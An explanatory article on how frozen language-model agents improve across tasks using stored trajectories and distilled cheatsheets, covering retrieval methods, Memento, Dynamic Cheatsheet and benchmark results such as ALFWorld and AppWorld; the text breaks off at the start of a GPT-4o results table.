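# How language-model agents learn from past tasks without retraining: stored trajectories and distilled cheatsheets

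## How a model with fixed weights can learn from past tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, calling a web service or typing a command. The model receives each result as text and uses it to choose its next action. Most agents carry nothing over from one task to the next. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that struggles with a login procedure today and will struggle with it again tomorrow unless someone rewrites its instructions by hand.

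Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces, and they do not change in ordinary use. Only the text that such a frozen model receives can change its behaviour. That text must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. During a task, the window fills with the instructions, the request and the result of each step. A model can learn a procedure from a few worked examples or a written rule in the window, which researchers call in-context learning. The effect lasts only while the text is in the window.

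An agent built on a frozen model can therefore improve from task to task only if something outside the model keeps a record and puts the useful part back into the context window. That record is the agent's memory, and it is built from trajectories. A trajectory records one attempt at a task: the request, the agent's reasoning and actions, what the environment returned, and the outcome if known. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, represents the core of a trajectory as a sequence of pairs, τ = ⟨(o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)⟩, where each o is an observation and each a is the action that followed.

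A memory soon outgrows the context window, so most designs need a way to choose which entries to show. They usually use text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (Shen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, which embeds the new problem, multiplies its embedding with that of every stored problem to get similarity scores, and takes the K entries that score highest. Many systems use cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as vectors and divides out their lengths, so the score is 1 when they point in the same direction. The match is only approximate. Fang and colleagues note that "I want an Amazon Prime membership" and "Sign me up for Amazon Prime" can score below 0.85, although they are the same task.

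### The loop

The agent reads its memory, acts, receives some feedback and writes to its memory. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, put this into two equations, for the i-th task in a sequence:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here x is the task, M the memory and y the agent's attempt. Gen is the frozen model attempting the task. Cur is the curator, the model (or the prompt given to a model) that determines what to write to memory. Gen and Cur can be the same model with different instructions. If the environment shows whether the attempt succeeded, for example through a passed test or a completed purchase, the curator also takes that as input. Suzgun and colleagues give their curator no correct answers, so it has to assess the quality of each attempt itself.

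The equations are general enough to cover every design. M is a growing collection of trajectories if Cur only appends the latest attempt, and a body of advice if Cur is a model that rewrites M using the latest attempt.

In the online setting, the memory M keeps changing during the test. In the offline setting, the designers first build M from a separate set of training tasks and then fix it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, which affects how to interpret a score. Offline, the agent uses the same memory for every test task. Online, it starts the first task with an empty memory and the last with whatever the earlier attempts left there, so the order of the tasks can change the result, and an average over the whole run combines early attempts made with little or no memory and later ones that could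 draw on past tasks.

### One household task, stored two ways

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen receives the request "put a clean apple in the fridge". This trajectory is invented and slightly shortened, but it uses the kind of commands such simulations accept.

| Agent's reasoning | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apples are often on a countertop. | go to countertop 1 | An apple and a knife are there. |
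| | take apple 1 from countertop 1 | The agent holds the apple. |
| The apple goes in the fridge. | go to fridge 1; open fridge 1; put apple 1 in fridge 1 | The apple is in the fridge. No sign that the task is complete. |
| The request was for a clean apple. | take apple 1 from fridge 1; go to sinkbasin 1 | The agent is at the sink with the apple. |
| | clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The apple is clean. |
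| | go to fridge 1; put apple 1 in fridge 1 | Task complete. |

A trajectory memory stores this record nearly unchanged, while a distilled memory stores what a model derived from it, which may be a single lesson such as "If the request asks for a clean, hot or cool object, wash, heat or cool it before taking it to its destination."

Suppose the next request is to put a hot potato on the countertop. If the agent has the trajectory in its window, it has the exact wording of commands that worked, but it must infer that it should use a microwave instead of the sink. An agent given the lesson instead has the general point and must find the commands. Zhao, Wang and colleagues call the trajectory raw experience and the lesson condensed experience. A curator may also merge several lessons into a more general one or rewrite the whole collection, and both are forms of consolidation.

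Both kinds of memory record how to do tasks, unlike the memory of a chat assistant that stores facts about its user. Fang and colleagues place Mem0 and Letta, two widely used memory systems, in the latter group because they extract facts from conversations. The benchmarks for personalised assistants surveyed in *MemU-Bench* (2026) likewise test whether an agent can recover fixed preferences such as habits and tastes. Knowing that a user is vegetarian can help an agent make choices the user prefers, but it will not help the agent operate a shopping site where it has failed before.

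The main alternative to an outside memory is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data and so stores experience in its weights. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) objected that fine-tuning is expensive and can damage abilities the model already had, and that the makers of the strongest models of the time kept the weights private. They also pointed out that anyone can read a memory made of text and delete a harmful entry, which is hard to do with a fine-tuned network. Some methods fall between the two approaches. The system in *ReTTT* (2026) writes its experience into temporary weights that last for a single task, and *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) lists a method that uses a stored memory to adjust the scores a model assigns to its possible actions. The designs discussed here keep the weights fixed and change only the model's input.

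### Measuring what a memory adds

The reference point is the no-memory baseline, in which the same agent does the same tasks with nothing stored. *DAEDALUS* (2026) uses this baseline to measure "the capability of the base agent alone". The prompt should stay the same too, because memory systems often add instructions that help by themselves. Suzgun and colleagues therefore also ran their agent with its full instructions and an empty memory.

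A comparison of average scores can hide a good deal of damage, and two further measures bring it out:

gain = (tasks failed without memory but solved with it) ÷ (tasks failed without memory)

regression = (tasks solved without memory but failed with it) ÷ (tasks solved without memory)

For example, an agent might solve six of ten tasks without memory. With memory A, it solves three of the four tasks it had failed, but fails two of the six it had solved. The gain is 3/4, or 75%, the regression is 2/6, or 33%, and the total rises to seven. With memory B, it solves one of the four tasks it had failed and still solves the other six, for a gain of 25%, a regression of zero, and the same total of seven. A and B have the same average accuracy, but most people running an agent on work it already does well would choose B.

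If *a* is the accuracy without memory, the accuracy with memory is *a* + (1 − *a*) × gain − *a* × regression. Regression therefore matters more the better the agent already is. At a baseline accuracy of 90%, a regression of 10% cancels a gain of 90%.

Regression is hard to measure because a model's output varies from run to run, so a task it solved yesterday may fail today even if memory played no part. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved at least once in ten runs without memory. The model solved an average of 58.5% of them per run without memory. Someone who counted all 33 as solved, then ran them once more with a memory that had no effect, would typically report a regression of a little over 40%. A fair measurement has to repeat the runs both with and without memory.

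### The test environments

AppWorld is a set of nine simulated applications, with roughly 450 functions, that an agent operates by writing Python code. *CONTRAMEM* (2026) says that automatic tests check that the agent made the required changes and disturbed nothing else. The tasks are grouped into scenarios. Each scenario is a template that yields several variants, usually three. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives the example of a request to buy a shirt in a given colour and size. Task goal completion is the percentage of individual tasks solved. Scenario goal completion is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent solved every variant, so an agent that succeeds only some of the time scores lower on it. The normal test set has 168 tasks in 56 scenarios, and the harder challenge set has 417 in 139.

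The task and scenario scores can move quite differently. On the normal set, Fang and colleagues' agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, completed 69.6% of tasks and 50.0% of scenarios without memory, and 73.2% and 64.3% with a distilled memory built offline. That is a gain of six tasks and eight scenarios. Completing eight more scenarios requires at least eight newly solved tasks, so at least two tasks that the baseline had solved must have failed with the memory in place, whether because of the memory or by chance.

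The other environments need less explanation.

- ALFWorld, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, is a household simulation in text, with six types of chore like the one with the apple. Its test in unfamiliar rooms has 134 tasks.
- ScienceWorld, from Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, has 30 elementary-school science tasks in a text world, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. Scores run from 0 to 1, with part credit for intermediate steps.
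- WebShop, from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy something that fits a description. The average score gives part credit for a near match, and the success rate counts only full matches.
- WebArena, from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, has 812 tasks on working, self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. It checks the outcome, whatever route the agent took.
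- ARC-AGI puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, from which the solver must infer a rule and apply it to a new grid. Zhang and colleagues built a stream of such puzzles with known families and known solutions, so that they could trace a bad lesson to the step that produced it.

### Early systems, 2023 and 2024

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carried written advice from one attempt to the next, but only on the same task. The agent tries a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If it failed, a model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. In the ALFWorld household tests, the memory held at most three reflections. Over repeated trials the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials. Because these tests measured retries of the same task,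 they provide little evidence about whether advice from one task helps with another.

ExpeL took that further step. It used Reflexion's retries to collect successes and failures on a set of training tasks, then drew on them in two ways. It retrieved the most similar past successes as worked examples, and it kept a numbered list of insights that a model had extracted by comparing trajectories. The model could add an insight, edit it, or vote it up or down, and an insight whose count reached zero was removed. At test time the agent had a single attempt at each new task. Zhao, Huang and colleagues ran the two halves separately, on ALFWorld and on HotpotQA, a set of questions to answer by searching Wikipedia:

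| Success rate | ALFWorld | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40% | 28% |
| Insights only | 50% | 36% |
| Retrieved successes only | 55% | 31% |
| Both | 59% | 39% |

Past successes helped more with the chores, and insights helped more with the questions. According to ExpeL, this is because chores depend on specific sequences of actions, which an example supplies, while searching for and weighing evidence benefits from general guidelines. The acting model was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the sizes of these differences may not hold for newer models.

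*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that stores programs. GPT-4 wrote code for each task the agent set itself and revised it after errors. The agent added the code to a skill library only after GPT-4, prompted separately, judged the task complete. It indexed each program by an embedding of its description and retrieved the five most relevant programs for a new task. In a fresh world with four unfamiliar tasks, Voyager needed about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task with its library and 26 to 36 without. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all twelve of its attempts at those tasks without Voyager's skills but succeeded in four with them.

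In 2024, Agent Workflow Memory applied distillation to web tasks. It turned trajectories into reusable workflows, which are sequences of steps that recur across many requests. Zhang and colleagues count it among the designs that update memory after every interaction. In 2025, Dynamic Cheatsheet stored advice in a single document, while ACE and ReasoningBank stored lessons as separate items.

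## Storing past trajectories and retrieving them

A trajectory memory stores records of past attempts, which the agent's software saves without needing a model to write them. When a new task arrives, the software searches for similar records and copies them into the prompt. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first agents to work this way, which operated web pages. It retrieved whole trajectories from a store of successful demonstrations and used them as examples. On MiniWoB++, a suite of small simulated computer tasks, the agent averaged 99.2% success across 64 tasks, using demonstrations from only 48 of them. An earlier prompting method averaged 90.6% across 54 tasks and needed separate demonstrations for each.

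Synapse used a fixed set of demonstrations. Later systems mostly store the agent's own attempts, so their designers have to decide which ones to keep.

### Which attempts to keep

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) store only successful trajectories, which an agent can imitate from start to finish. A failed trajectory mixes sound steps with mistakes, so it is of little use for imitation until someone has identified the mistakes.

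Other designs keep failures and label them. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a comparison system that saves every completed attempt. For a new problem, it retrieves the most similar success and the most similar failure, each labeled with the outcome the environment returned.

Both policies need a reliable judgment of whether the agent succeeded. Sarukkai and colleagues left question-answering tasks out of their tests partly because results there would depend on how well a model judges its own answers. Even a correct judgment covers only the outcome, and an agent can make bad decisions and still succeed. They found that some successful trajectories led to failures for this reason when the agent retrieved them later. A later section covers how such errors spread.

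### Finding the nearest records

Each record needs a search key, the text that the system embeds and compares. The simplest key is the task description. Synapse added the starting state of the screen, or the name and subject area of the website. The system then computes the cosine similarity between the new task's embedding **q** and each stored embedding **e**:

sim(**q**, **e**) = (**q** · **e**) ÷ (‖**q**‖ ‖**e**‖)

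Here **q** · **e** is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖**q**‖ is the length of **q**.

Suppose the new request is "put a hot potato on the countertop" and the store holds three household tasks. The embeddings below are invented and have three entries each, instead of the hundreds in a real embedding. The new request's embedding is (2, 2, 1).

| Stored task | Embedding | Similarity |
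|---|---|---|
| put a potato on the countertop | (2, 2, 0) | 0.94 |
| put a hot egg on the dining table | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 |
| put a clean apple in the fridge | (2, 1, −2) | 0.44 |

For the egg, the products add up to 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 and both lengths are 3, so the score is 8/9, or 0.89.

With k = 1, the agent receives only the best match, the potato record. That record has the same object and destination as the new task, but an agent that copies it will put a cold potato on the countertop. The egg record contains the missing step, heating the object in the microwave, but it ranks second because the word "hot" hardly affects the score, even though it changes the whole plan. With k = 2, the agent receives both records and has to work out which one to follow.

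Some systems add a step to screen out misleading matches. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a system that filters records by task type before ranking them and returns up to five by default. If the store labels one task as heating and the other as moving, the filter removes the misleading potato record. The system in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) uses embeddings to fetch five candidates, then has a separate ranker choose one, on the grounds that a search may return a reusable workflow, "a superficial match, or nothing useful".

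Retrieval can also take a record's history into account. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) adds two terms to the similarity score, each with its own weight. If the agent has used a record u times and succeeded s times, the terms are s/(u + 1) and 1/(u + 1). A potato record with two successes in nine uses would get 0.2 for the first term, and an egg record with eight successes in nine would get 0.8. The second term favours records that the agent has rarely used, so that they get tried too.

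A system can also return nothing when the best match is poor. The household planner in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) retrieves part of a past attempt only if it lies within a set distance of the present situation, and the model may still reject it. Such a cut-off protects against irrelevant records, but it would not exclude the potato example, which has a high score.

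### Putting records in the prompt

Retrieved records usually go in the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the task. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) inserts them there as a block that lists successful and unsuccessful trajectories under separate headings, without having a model summarise or rewrite them first.

Many agents retrieve once, at the start. Sarukkai and colleagues' agent searches again at every decision, with keys that change as the task proceeds:

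1. It searches by the goal alone and uses the plans of similar tasks to draft a plan.
2. Before the first action, it searches by goal, plan and first observation.
3. From then on it searches by goal, plan and its own latest reasoning.

When there are several keys, the system averages their cosine similarities. It then finds the most similar step in each chosen record and shows the agent a window of up to five steps around it. The system uses the agent's reasoning as a key instead of the observation because the reasoning is in ordinary language, which a general-purpose embedding handles better than output specific to one environment.

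Searching again can correct a bad first match. Once the agent in the kitchen has reasoned that the potato must be hot, its next search is more likely to find the egg and the microwave. But Ferraz and colleagues got mixed results when they compared the two schedules on ALFWorld, using an 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral 3-8B, with four records in the prompt. Searching at every step raised success from 63.5% to 70.6% on an easier group of chores but lowered it from 65.0% to 55.7% on a harder group. They attribute the drop to each search removing the records that supported earlier actions while the actions stay in the prompt. The two schedules also used different search keys, so timing may not account for all the difference. AdaMEM, a design that keeps both trajectories and lessons, also retrieves at every step.

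### Why a worked record helps

In one MiniWoB++ task, the agent has to use a terminal to delete a file whose name has a certain ending. A written plan might be to list the files and then remove the right one. A trajectory shows the agent typing the listing command, pressing enter, reading the file names, typing the command to remove one of them, and pressing enter again. Zheng and colleagues point out that this fixed alternation of observations and actions gives the model a format to continue. It also shows the model when it can issue two actions together and when it has to wait for a result.

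Sarukkai and colleagues relied on this effect in ALFWorld, where they gave the agent no list of commands, so it had to learn them from the examples. Even a full list may not be enough. Ferraz and colleagues listed every ALFWorld command and its grammar in the prompt, yet frozen Ministral solved only 4.5% of the tasks without records, compared with 64.2% when given four retrieved records.

Part of that improvement comes from records of different kinds of tasks. On the easier chores, such as cleaning an object or examining it under a lamp, Ministral solved 8.2% without records. It solved 40.2% when the store held only records of harder chores, such as heating an object, cooling one or moving two, and 63.5% when the store held records of both. Records of a different chore can't supply the full solution, so they probably helped mostly by showing how to phrase commands and search a room.

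A rule-based program supplied with the environment produced the stored trajectories in these tests, so the tests show what a frozen model can do with trajectories it did not produce. Sarukkai and colleagues tested whether an agent can build a useful store from its own trajectories.

### Growing a store from the agent's own successes

The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and started with 18 human examples for ALFWorld, 10 for InterCode-SQL and 4 for Wordcraft. In InterCode-SQL, the agent queries a database to answer a question, and in Wordcraft, it combines elements to make a target element. The agent then worked through 3,500 training tasks for ALFWorld, 800 for InterCode-SQL and 4,000 for Wordcraft, and added each successful trajectory to the store. The test tasks were separate.

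Repeated runs of this procedure produced stores of quite different quality. An early record influences many later attempts, whose records then enter the store, so small random differences grow. Sarukkai and colleagues tried two ways of using this variation.

The first selects among whole stores. Five copies of the agent each build their own store, and a copy of the best-performing store replaces the worst when the number of attempted tasks reaches 10 and each time that number doubles.

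The second selects individual records. It gives each trajectory τ a score:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) ÷ Σ fᵢ(τ)

The sums run over the tasks for which the agent retrieved τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times it retrieved τ during that task. If the agent retrieved a record six times in one solved task, three times in another and once in a failed one, the score is 9/10. Records retrieved for fewer than three tasks get the average success rate instead. For each training task, the final store keeps only the highest-scoring success from the five copies.

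| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Plus all of the agent's successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| With selection of stores | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| With selection of records | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| With both | 93% | 82% | 69% |

These figures are averages of five runs, with reported margins of one to three points, so several of the differences between the selection methods could be due to chance. The increase on ALFWorld from simply keeping successes is much larger than those margins. It raised GPT-4o-mini to the level of the larger GPT-4o, which solved 88% of the tasks with the human examples alone. The baseline agent would have needed two or three tries at each task to do as well.

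The agent in the top row already retrieved human examples, so that row is not a no-memory baseline, and the table shows what an agent's own records add to human ones. The human examples also mattered. When Sarukkai and colleagues started the Wordcraft agent with an empty store, it improved but still had not caught up after 4,000 tasks with the version that started with examples.

Selecting records helped most on Wordcraft. Sarukkai and colleagues also built stores from the lowest-scoring successes. These did worse at every size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, but only at small sizes on InterCode-SQL. So the score picks out better examples, at least in part. But it is still only a correlation, and a record that happens to resemble easy tasks will score well whatever its quality.

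On ALFWorld, the agent's score rose from 73% to 84% over the first 100 training tasks, and by only five more points over the remaining 3,400. As the store grows, the agent retrieves each new record less often, so each has less influence.

Sarukkai and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the records in their doubly selected store. The fine-tuned agent solved 96% of tasks in ALFWorld, 79% in InterCode-SQL and 74% in Wordcraft. An agent that retrieved the same records instead of being trained on them scored three to five points lower on two of the benchmarks and three points higher on the other.

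### Memento: learning which cases to retrieve

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a retriever to predict which past records will help the agent succeed, since those may not be the records of the most similar tasks, which cosine similarity would find. The agent answers research questions with web search and other tools. One frozen model, GPT-4.1, plans, and another carries out the steps. The memory is a bank of cases, each consisting of a task, the plan and whether it succeeded. It includes both successes and failures but keeps only the final step of each trajectory, so the cases are much shorter than full records.

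They write the agent's behaviour as

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over the cases c in memory M. Here μ is the probability of retrieving case c in situation s, and p is the probability that the language model takes action a after reading it. The model fixes p, but μ is free to change.

Suppose the kitchen agent heats the potato with probability 0.9 after reading the egg record and 0.4 after reading the potato record. If it retrieves the egg record 70% of the time and the potato record otherwise, it heats the potato with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If it retrieves the egg record 90% of the time instead, the probability rises to 0.85, with no change to the model.

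In the general theory, each case has a value Q, the reward to expect from retrieving it, and the best policy retrieves cases with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets how widely the choices spread. The working system is simpler. A small two-layer network takes the embeddings of a task and a case and estimates the probability that the case will lead to success. After each task, the outcome r (1 or 0) supplies a training example with the loss

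L = −r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q)

which is small when the network gave a high probability to a case that worked or a low one to a case that did not. The agent then reads the K cases with the highest Q. The language models stay frozen throughout, and only the small network learns.

Memento's best-known result is 87.9% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require many steps of search and tool use. A question counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and the agent made three passes over the same questions, storing its attempts as it went. The result is therefore closer to Reflexion's retries than to a test of transfer to new questions. Elsewhere in the paper, the same pair of models gets 70.9% with a single attempt. The agent scored 79.4% on GAIA's separate test questions, using only the cases gathered during validation. Zhou and colleagues compared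 runs with and without cases only on other benchmarks, so the GAIA scores don't show how much the memory contributed.

The evidence on transfer is better. The case bank held cases from four sets of factual questions, and the agent was tested on three other sets with different styles of question. Retrieving four cases raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. All seven sets involve looking up facts on the web, so this is transfer between similar tasks.

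The learned retriever itself adds little. Over five passes through the seven sets, accuracy went as follows:

| Memento version | First pass | Fifth pass |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.7% | 84.5% |
| Cases chosen by cosine similarity | 79.8% | 84.9% |
| Cases chosen by the learned network | 80.5% | 85.4% |

The advantage of learned retrieval looks small: in the only direct test, the network's lead over cosine similarity never exceeded about one point. The version without cases also improved by almost six points, so the case bank cannot have caused most of the rise. A separate comparison on the same sets found a larger benefit, with cases raising the score from 72.2% to 80.4% on a measure that gives credit for partly matching answers. The value of the memory is therefore uncertain by several points.

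### Training the model to use what it retrieves

Ferraz and colleagues then changed the memory and also trained the models, so these results do not isolate the effect of memory. They do show how much of a record's value goes unused when the model is frozen.

They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones in place. The training covered only the easier group of tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. One version trained on ordinary trajectories. Another had two retrieved records in its prompt throughout training, so that it could learn to draw on them. For Ministral 3-8B, success rates were:

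| Version | ALFWorld, easier | ALFWorld, harder | ScienceWorld, easier | ScienceWorld, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with records | 54.8% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuned, no records | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuned, records added at test | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuned with records | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model completed nearly all the ALFWorld chores covered in training, but on the other chores it did worse than the frozen model with records in its prompt. Training with records in the prompt gave the best result on both groups of harder tasks. Training had not covered those harder tasks, but the store contained expert records of them. Results were similar for three other models, except that Gemma 3-4B gained nothing on the harder ScienceWorld tasks.

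In ALFWorld, failed attempts helped the model trained with records but not the frozen model. Ministral first attempted the 61 harder tasks without records and failed all of them. Ferraz and colleagues then used only those failed attempts as the store for a second try. The frozen model still solved none, while the trained model solved 60.7%, compared with 30.6% when its store was empty. This benefit did not carry over to ScienceWorld, where the trained model solved only 4.7% with its own earlier attempts and 3.1% without any. For a small frozen model, at least, the ALFWorld result supports storing only successes.

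### The costs of keeping whole records

Whole trajectories are long. In Ferraz and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, adding four trajectories increased the average prompt from about 490 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 5,600, and the agent reads the prompt at every step. But the agent also finished in 26 steps on average instead of 48, so running time rose by only 28%. Length was a bigger problem in 2023, when a single web page could fill the context window. Synapse therefore cut each page down to a few elements. On one benchmark of real websites, it kept five elements of the current page, while a rival method kept 50. The five included the element the agent needed only 53% of the time, compared with 86% for the 50, but the agent still chose more correct steps than it did with the rival method.

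A store that only appends also grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues mention a long-standing concern that the effort of searching a large store can outweigh the benefit of its records. At the sizes tested so far, searching takes little computation. Sarukkai and colleagues spent less than 5% of their computing time on embedding, storage and retrieval. Collecting the records took much more, with about two million model calls for ALFWorld alone. Growth can also hurt performance, as they found when success rates dipped within a run after the agent added certain trajectories.

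The most serious weakness is probably that the stored tasks must closely match the new one. With four records in the prompt, frozen Ministral solved 65.0% of the harder ALFWorld chores when the store included chores of the same types and 7.1% when it held only the easier ones. *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic–Procedural Memory* likewise describes full trajectories as often "too context-specific to transfer". Its system stores which tool calls tend to follow one another, with a short summary of the circumstances, so an agent can reuse the part of an old attempt that overlaps with the new task.

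## Dynamic Cheatsheet: one document of advice, rewritten after each task

Dynamic Cheatsheet gives the model a single document of advice instead of records of past attempts. The model reads the document before each task and rewrites all of it afterward, keeping whatever seems likely to help again. Suzgun and colleagues released the method in April 2025 and published it at EACL, a conference on language processing, in March 2026.

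*Dynamic Cheatsheet* tests its method on exam questions and number puzzles. The model could run Python code, but the tasks did not involve operating a website or a household. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) points out that improvements on independent questions like these often come from short rules and pieces of code, whereas an agent in an environment such as AppWorld needs detailed procedures that are hard to compress. A short document of advice therefore suits these tests better than it would suit most agent work.

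### Two variants

The same frozen model acts as both generator and curator. The generator attempts each task. The curator's job is to update the document without access to the correct answers, by saving what looks reusable, fixing or deleting advice that turned out to be wrong or inferior, and keeping the document compact.

The cumulative variant, DC-Cu, follows the basic loop of Gen and Cur given earlier. The generator answers the i-th question, xᵢ, using the current cheatsheet, Mᵢ, and the curator then uses that answer, yᵢ, to write the next cheatsheet, Mᵢ₊₁. Suzgun and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this design. The curator cannot adapt the cheatsheet to a question before the generator answers it, and the only record of a past attempt is what the curator copied into the cheatsheet.

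Their retrieval variant, DC-RS, also saves every past question with the model's answer, and it rewrites the cheatsheet before answering:

Rᵢ = Retr(xᵢ, {(xⱼ, yⱼ) : j < i}, k)

Mᵢ = Cur(Mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, Rᵢ)

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Retr finds the k past questions most similar to the new one, by cosine similarity, and returns them with the model's answers. Suzgun and colleagues used k = 3 because raising k to 5 or 7 did not significantly improve results.

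In the cumulative variant, the generator answers the 50th question in a sequence, for example, using the cheatsheet as it stood after question 49, and the curator then rewrites the cheatsheet in light of that answer. In the retrieval variant, the system picks three of the 49 earlier questions, and the curator rewrites the cheatsheet using the attempts at those three and the text of question 50 before the generator answers. In this variant, the attempt at question 50 can affect the cheatsheet only if a later question is similar enough for the system to retrieve that attempt.

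The retrieval step doesn't check whether the past answers were right. Gu, Liu and Yen-Ko's *Dynamic Ledger*, a Stanford student project that Suzgun mentored, points out that a confident wrong answer can therefore mislead the generator. In the retrieval variant, the model also processes each question twice, once as curator and once as generator, so some of the benefit could come from the extra pass rather than from past experience.

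The curator's instructions in the retrieval variant allow a cheatsheet of about 2,000 to 2,500 words, with sections for code, general heuristics, edge cases and specialised knowledge. Each lesson has a description, an example, the numbers of the questions it came from, and a count of how often it has helped solve a problem. The curator updates this count using its own unaided judgment, as it does for the rest of the document. The prompt also includes a warning to copy over everything worth keeping, because the new version completely replaces the old one.

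### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number once. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Language models of 2024 did badly at this without running code, but a program can solve it almost instantly by checking every expression. There are at most 7,680, because four numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, the three operations between them can be chosen in 64 ways, and the parentheses can be placed in five ways.

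GPT-4o solved 10 of the 100 puzzles with a minimal prompt. With the cheatsheet, it solved 93 in the cumulative variant and 99 in the retrieval variant. Early in the sequence, the model wrote a Python program that tried all the combinations, and the curator saved it. From then on, the generator ran roughly the same code on each new puzzle. By the end, the cheatsheet entry had a short description of the game, a worked example, some tips, the code, and a usage count of 99.

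With the same instructions and puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12% to 14% in both variants. It kept doing the arithmetic by hand instead of writing a program, so its cheatsheet never contained one to reuse. It probably could have adopted a mechanical method, since it stored a systematic routine in another test, the Math Equation Balancer, where the model has to fill in missing operators, as in 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. Claude solved all 250 of those problems in the cumulative variant, compared with 56.4% when the cheatsheet stayed empty.

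The cheatsheet can thus spread a good method to a hundred tasks, but the model has to come up with the method first, and whether it does may depend on a single early attempt. Suzgun and colleagues could not afford to repeat every experiment, so these results don't show how often GPT-4o would find the program or Claude would miss it.

Dynamic Cheatsheet's best evidence for distilling experience instead of copying it also comes from the Game of 24. When the system pasted similar past attempts into the prompt verbatim, GPT-4o solved 6% of the puzzles, compared with 19% when it had the same instructions and no past attempts. This is probably because most of the early attempts tried to solve the puzzles by hand and failed, and the model imitated them. A curator can pick out the one attempt that used a program and show it to the generator every time, whereas similarity search chooses attempts by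 comparing the numbers in the puzzles, regardless of how well the solutions worked.

Verbatim copying didn't hurt GPT-4o on the equation problems. It already solved 88% of them with an empty cheatsheet, so most of the attempts it could copy were good, and it solved 100% with those attempts available.

### Where the improvements came from

The other tests are less uniform. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a difficult competition for high-school students. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Suzgun and colleagues also drew 250 engineering questions and 250 physics questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers professional-level subjects.

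They compared five set-ups. The minimal prompt asks for an answer in a given format and does little else. The other four share a much longer prompt, which tells the model to plan, check its work and write Python code where useful. One of these keeps the cheatsheet empty, one pastes in similar past cases verbatim, and the last two are the cheatsheet variants. The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in percent, were:

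| Test | Minimal prompt | Empty cheatsheet | Past cases verbatim | Cumulative | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Game of 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Equation Balancer | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
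| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 61.2 | 57.2 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 74.0 | 75.6 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 82.0 |

And for GPT-4o:

| Test | Minimal prompt | Empty cheatsheet | Past cases verbatim | Cumulative | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
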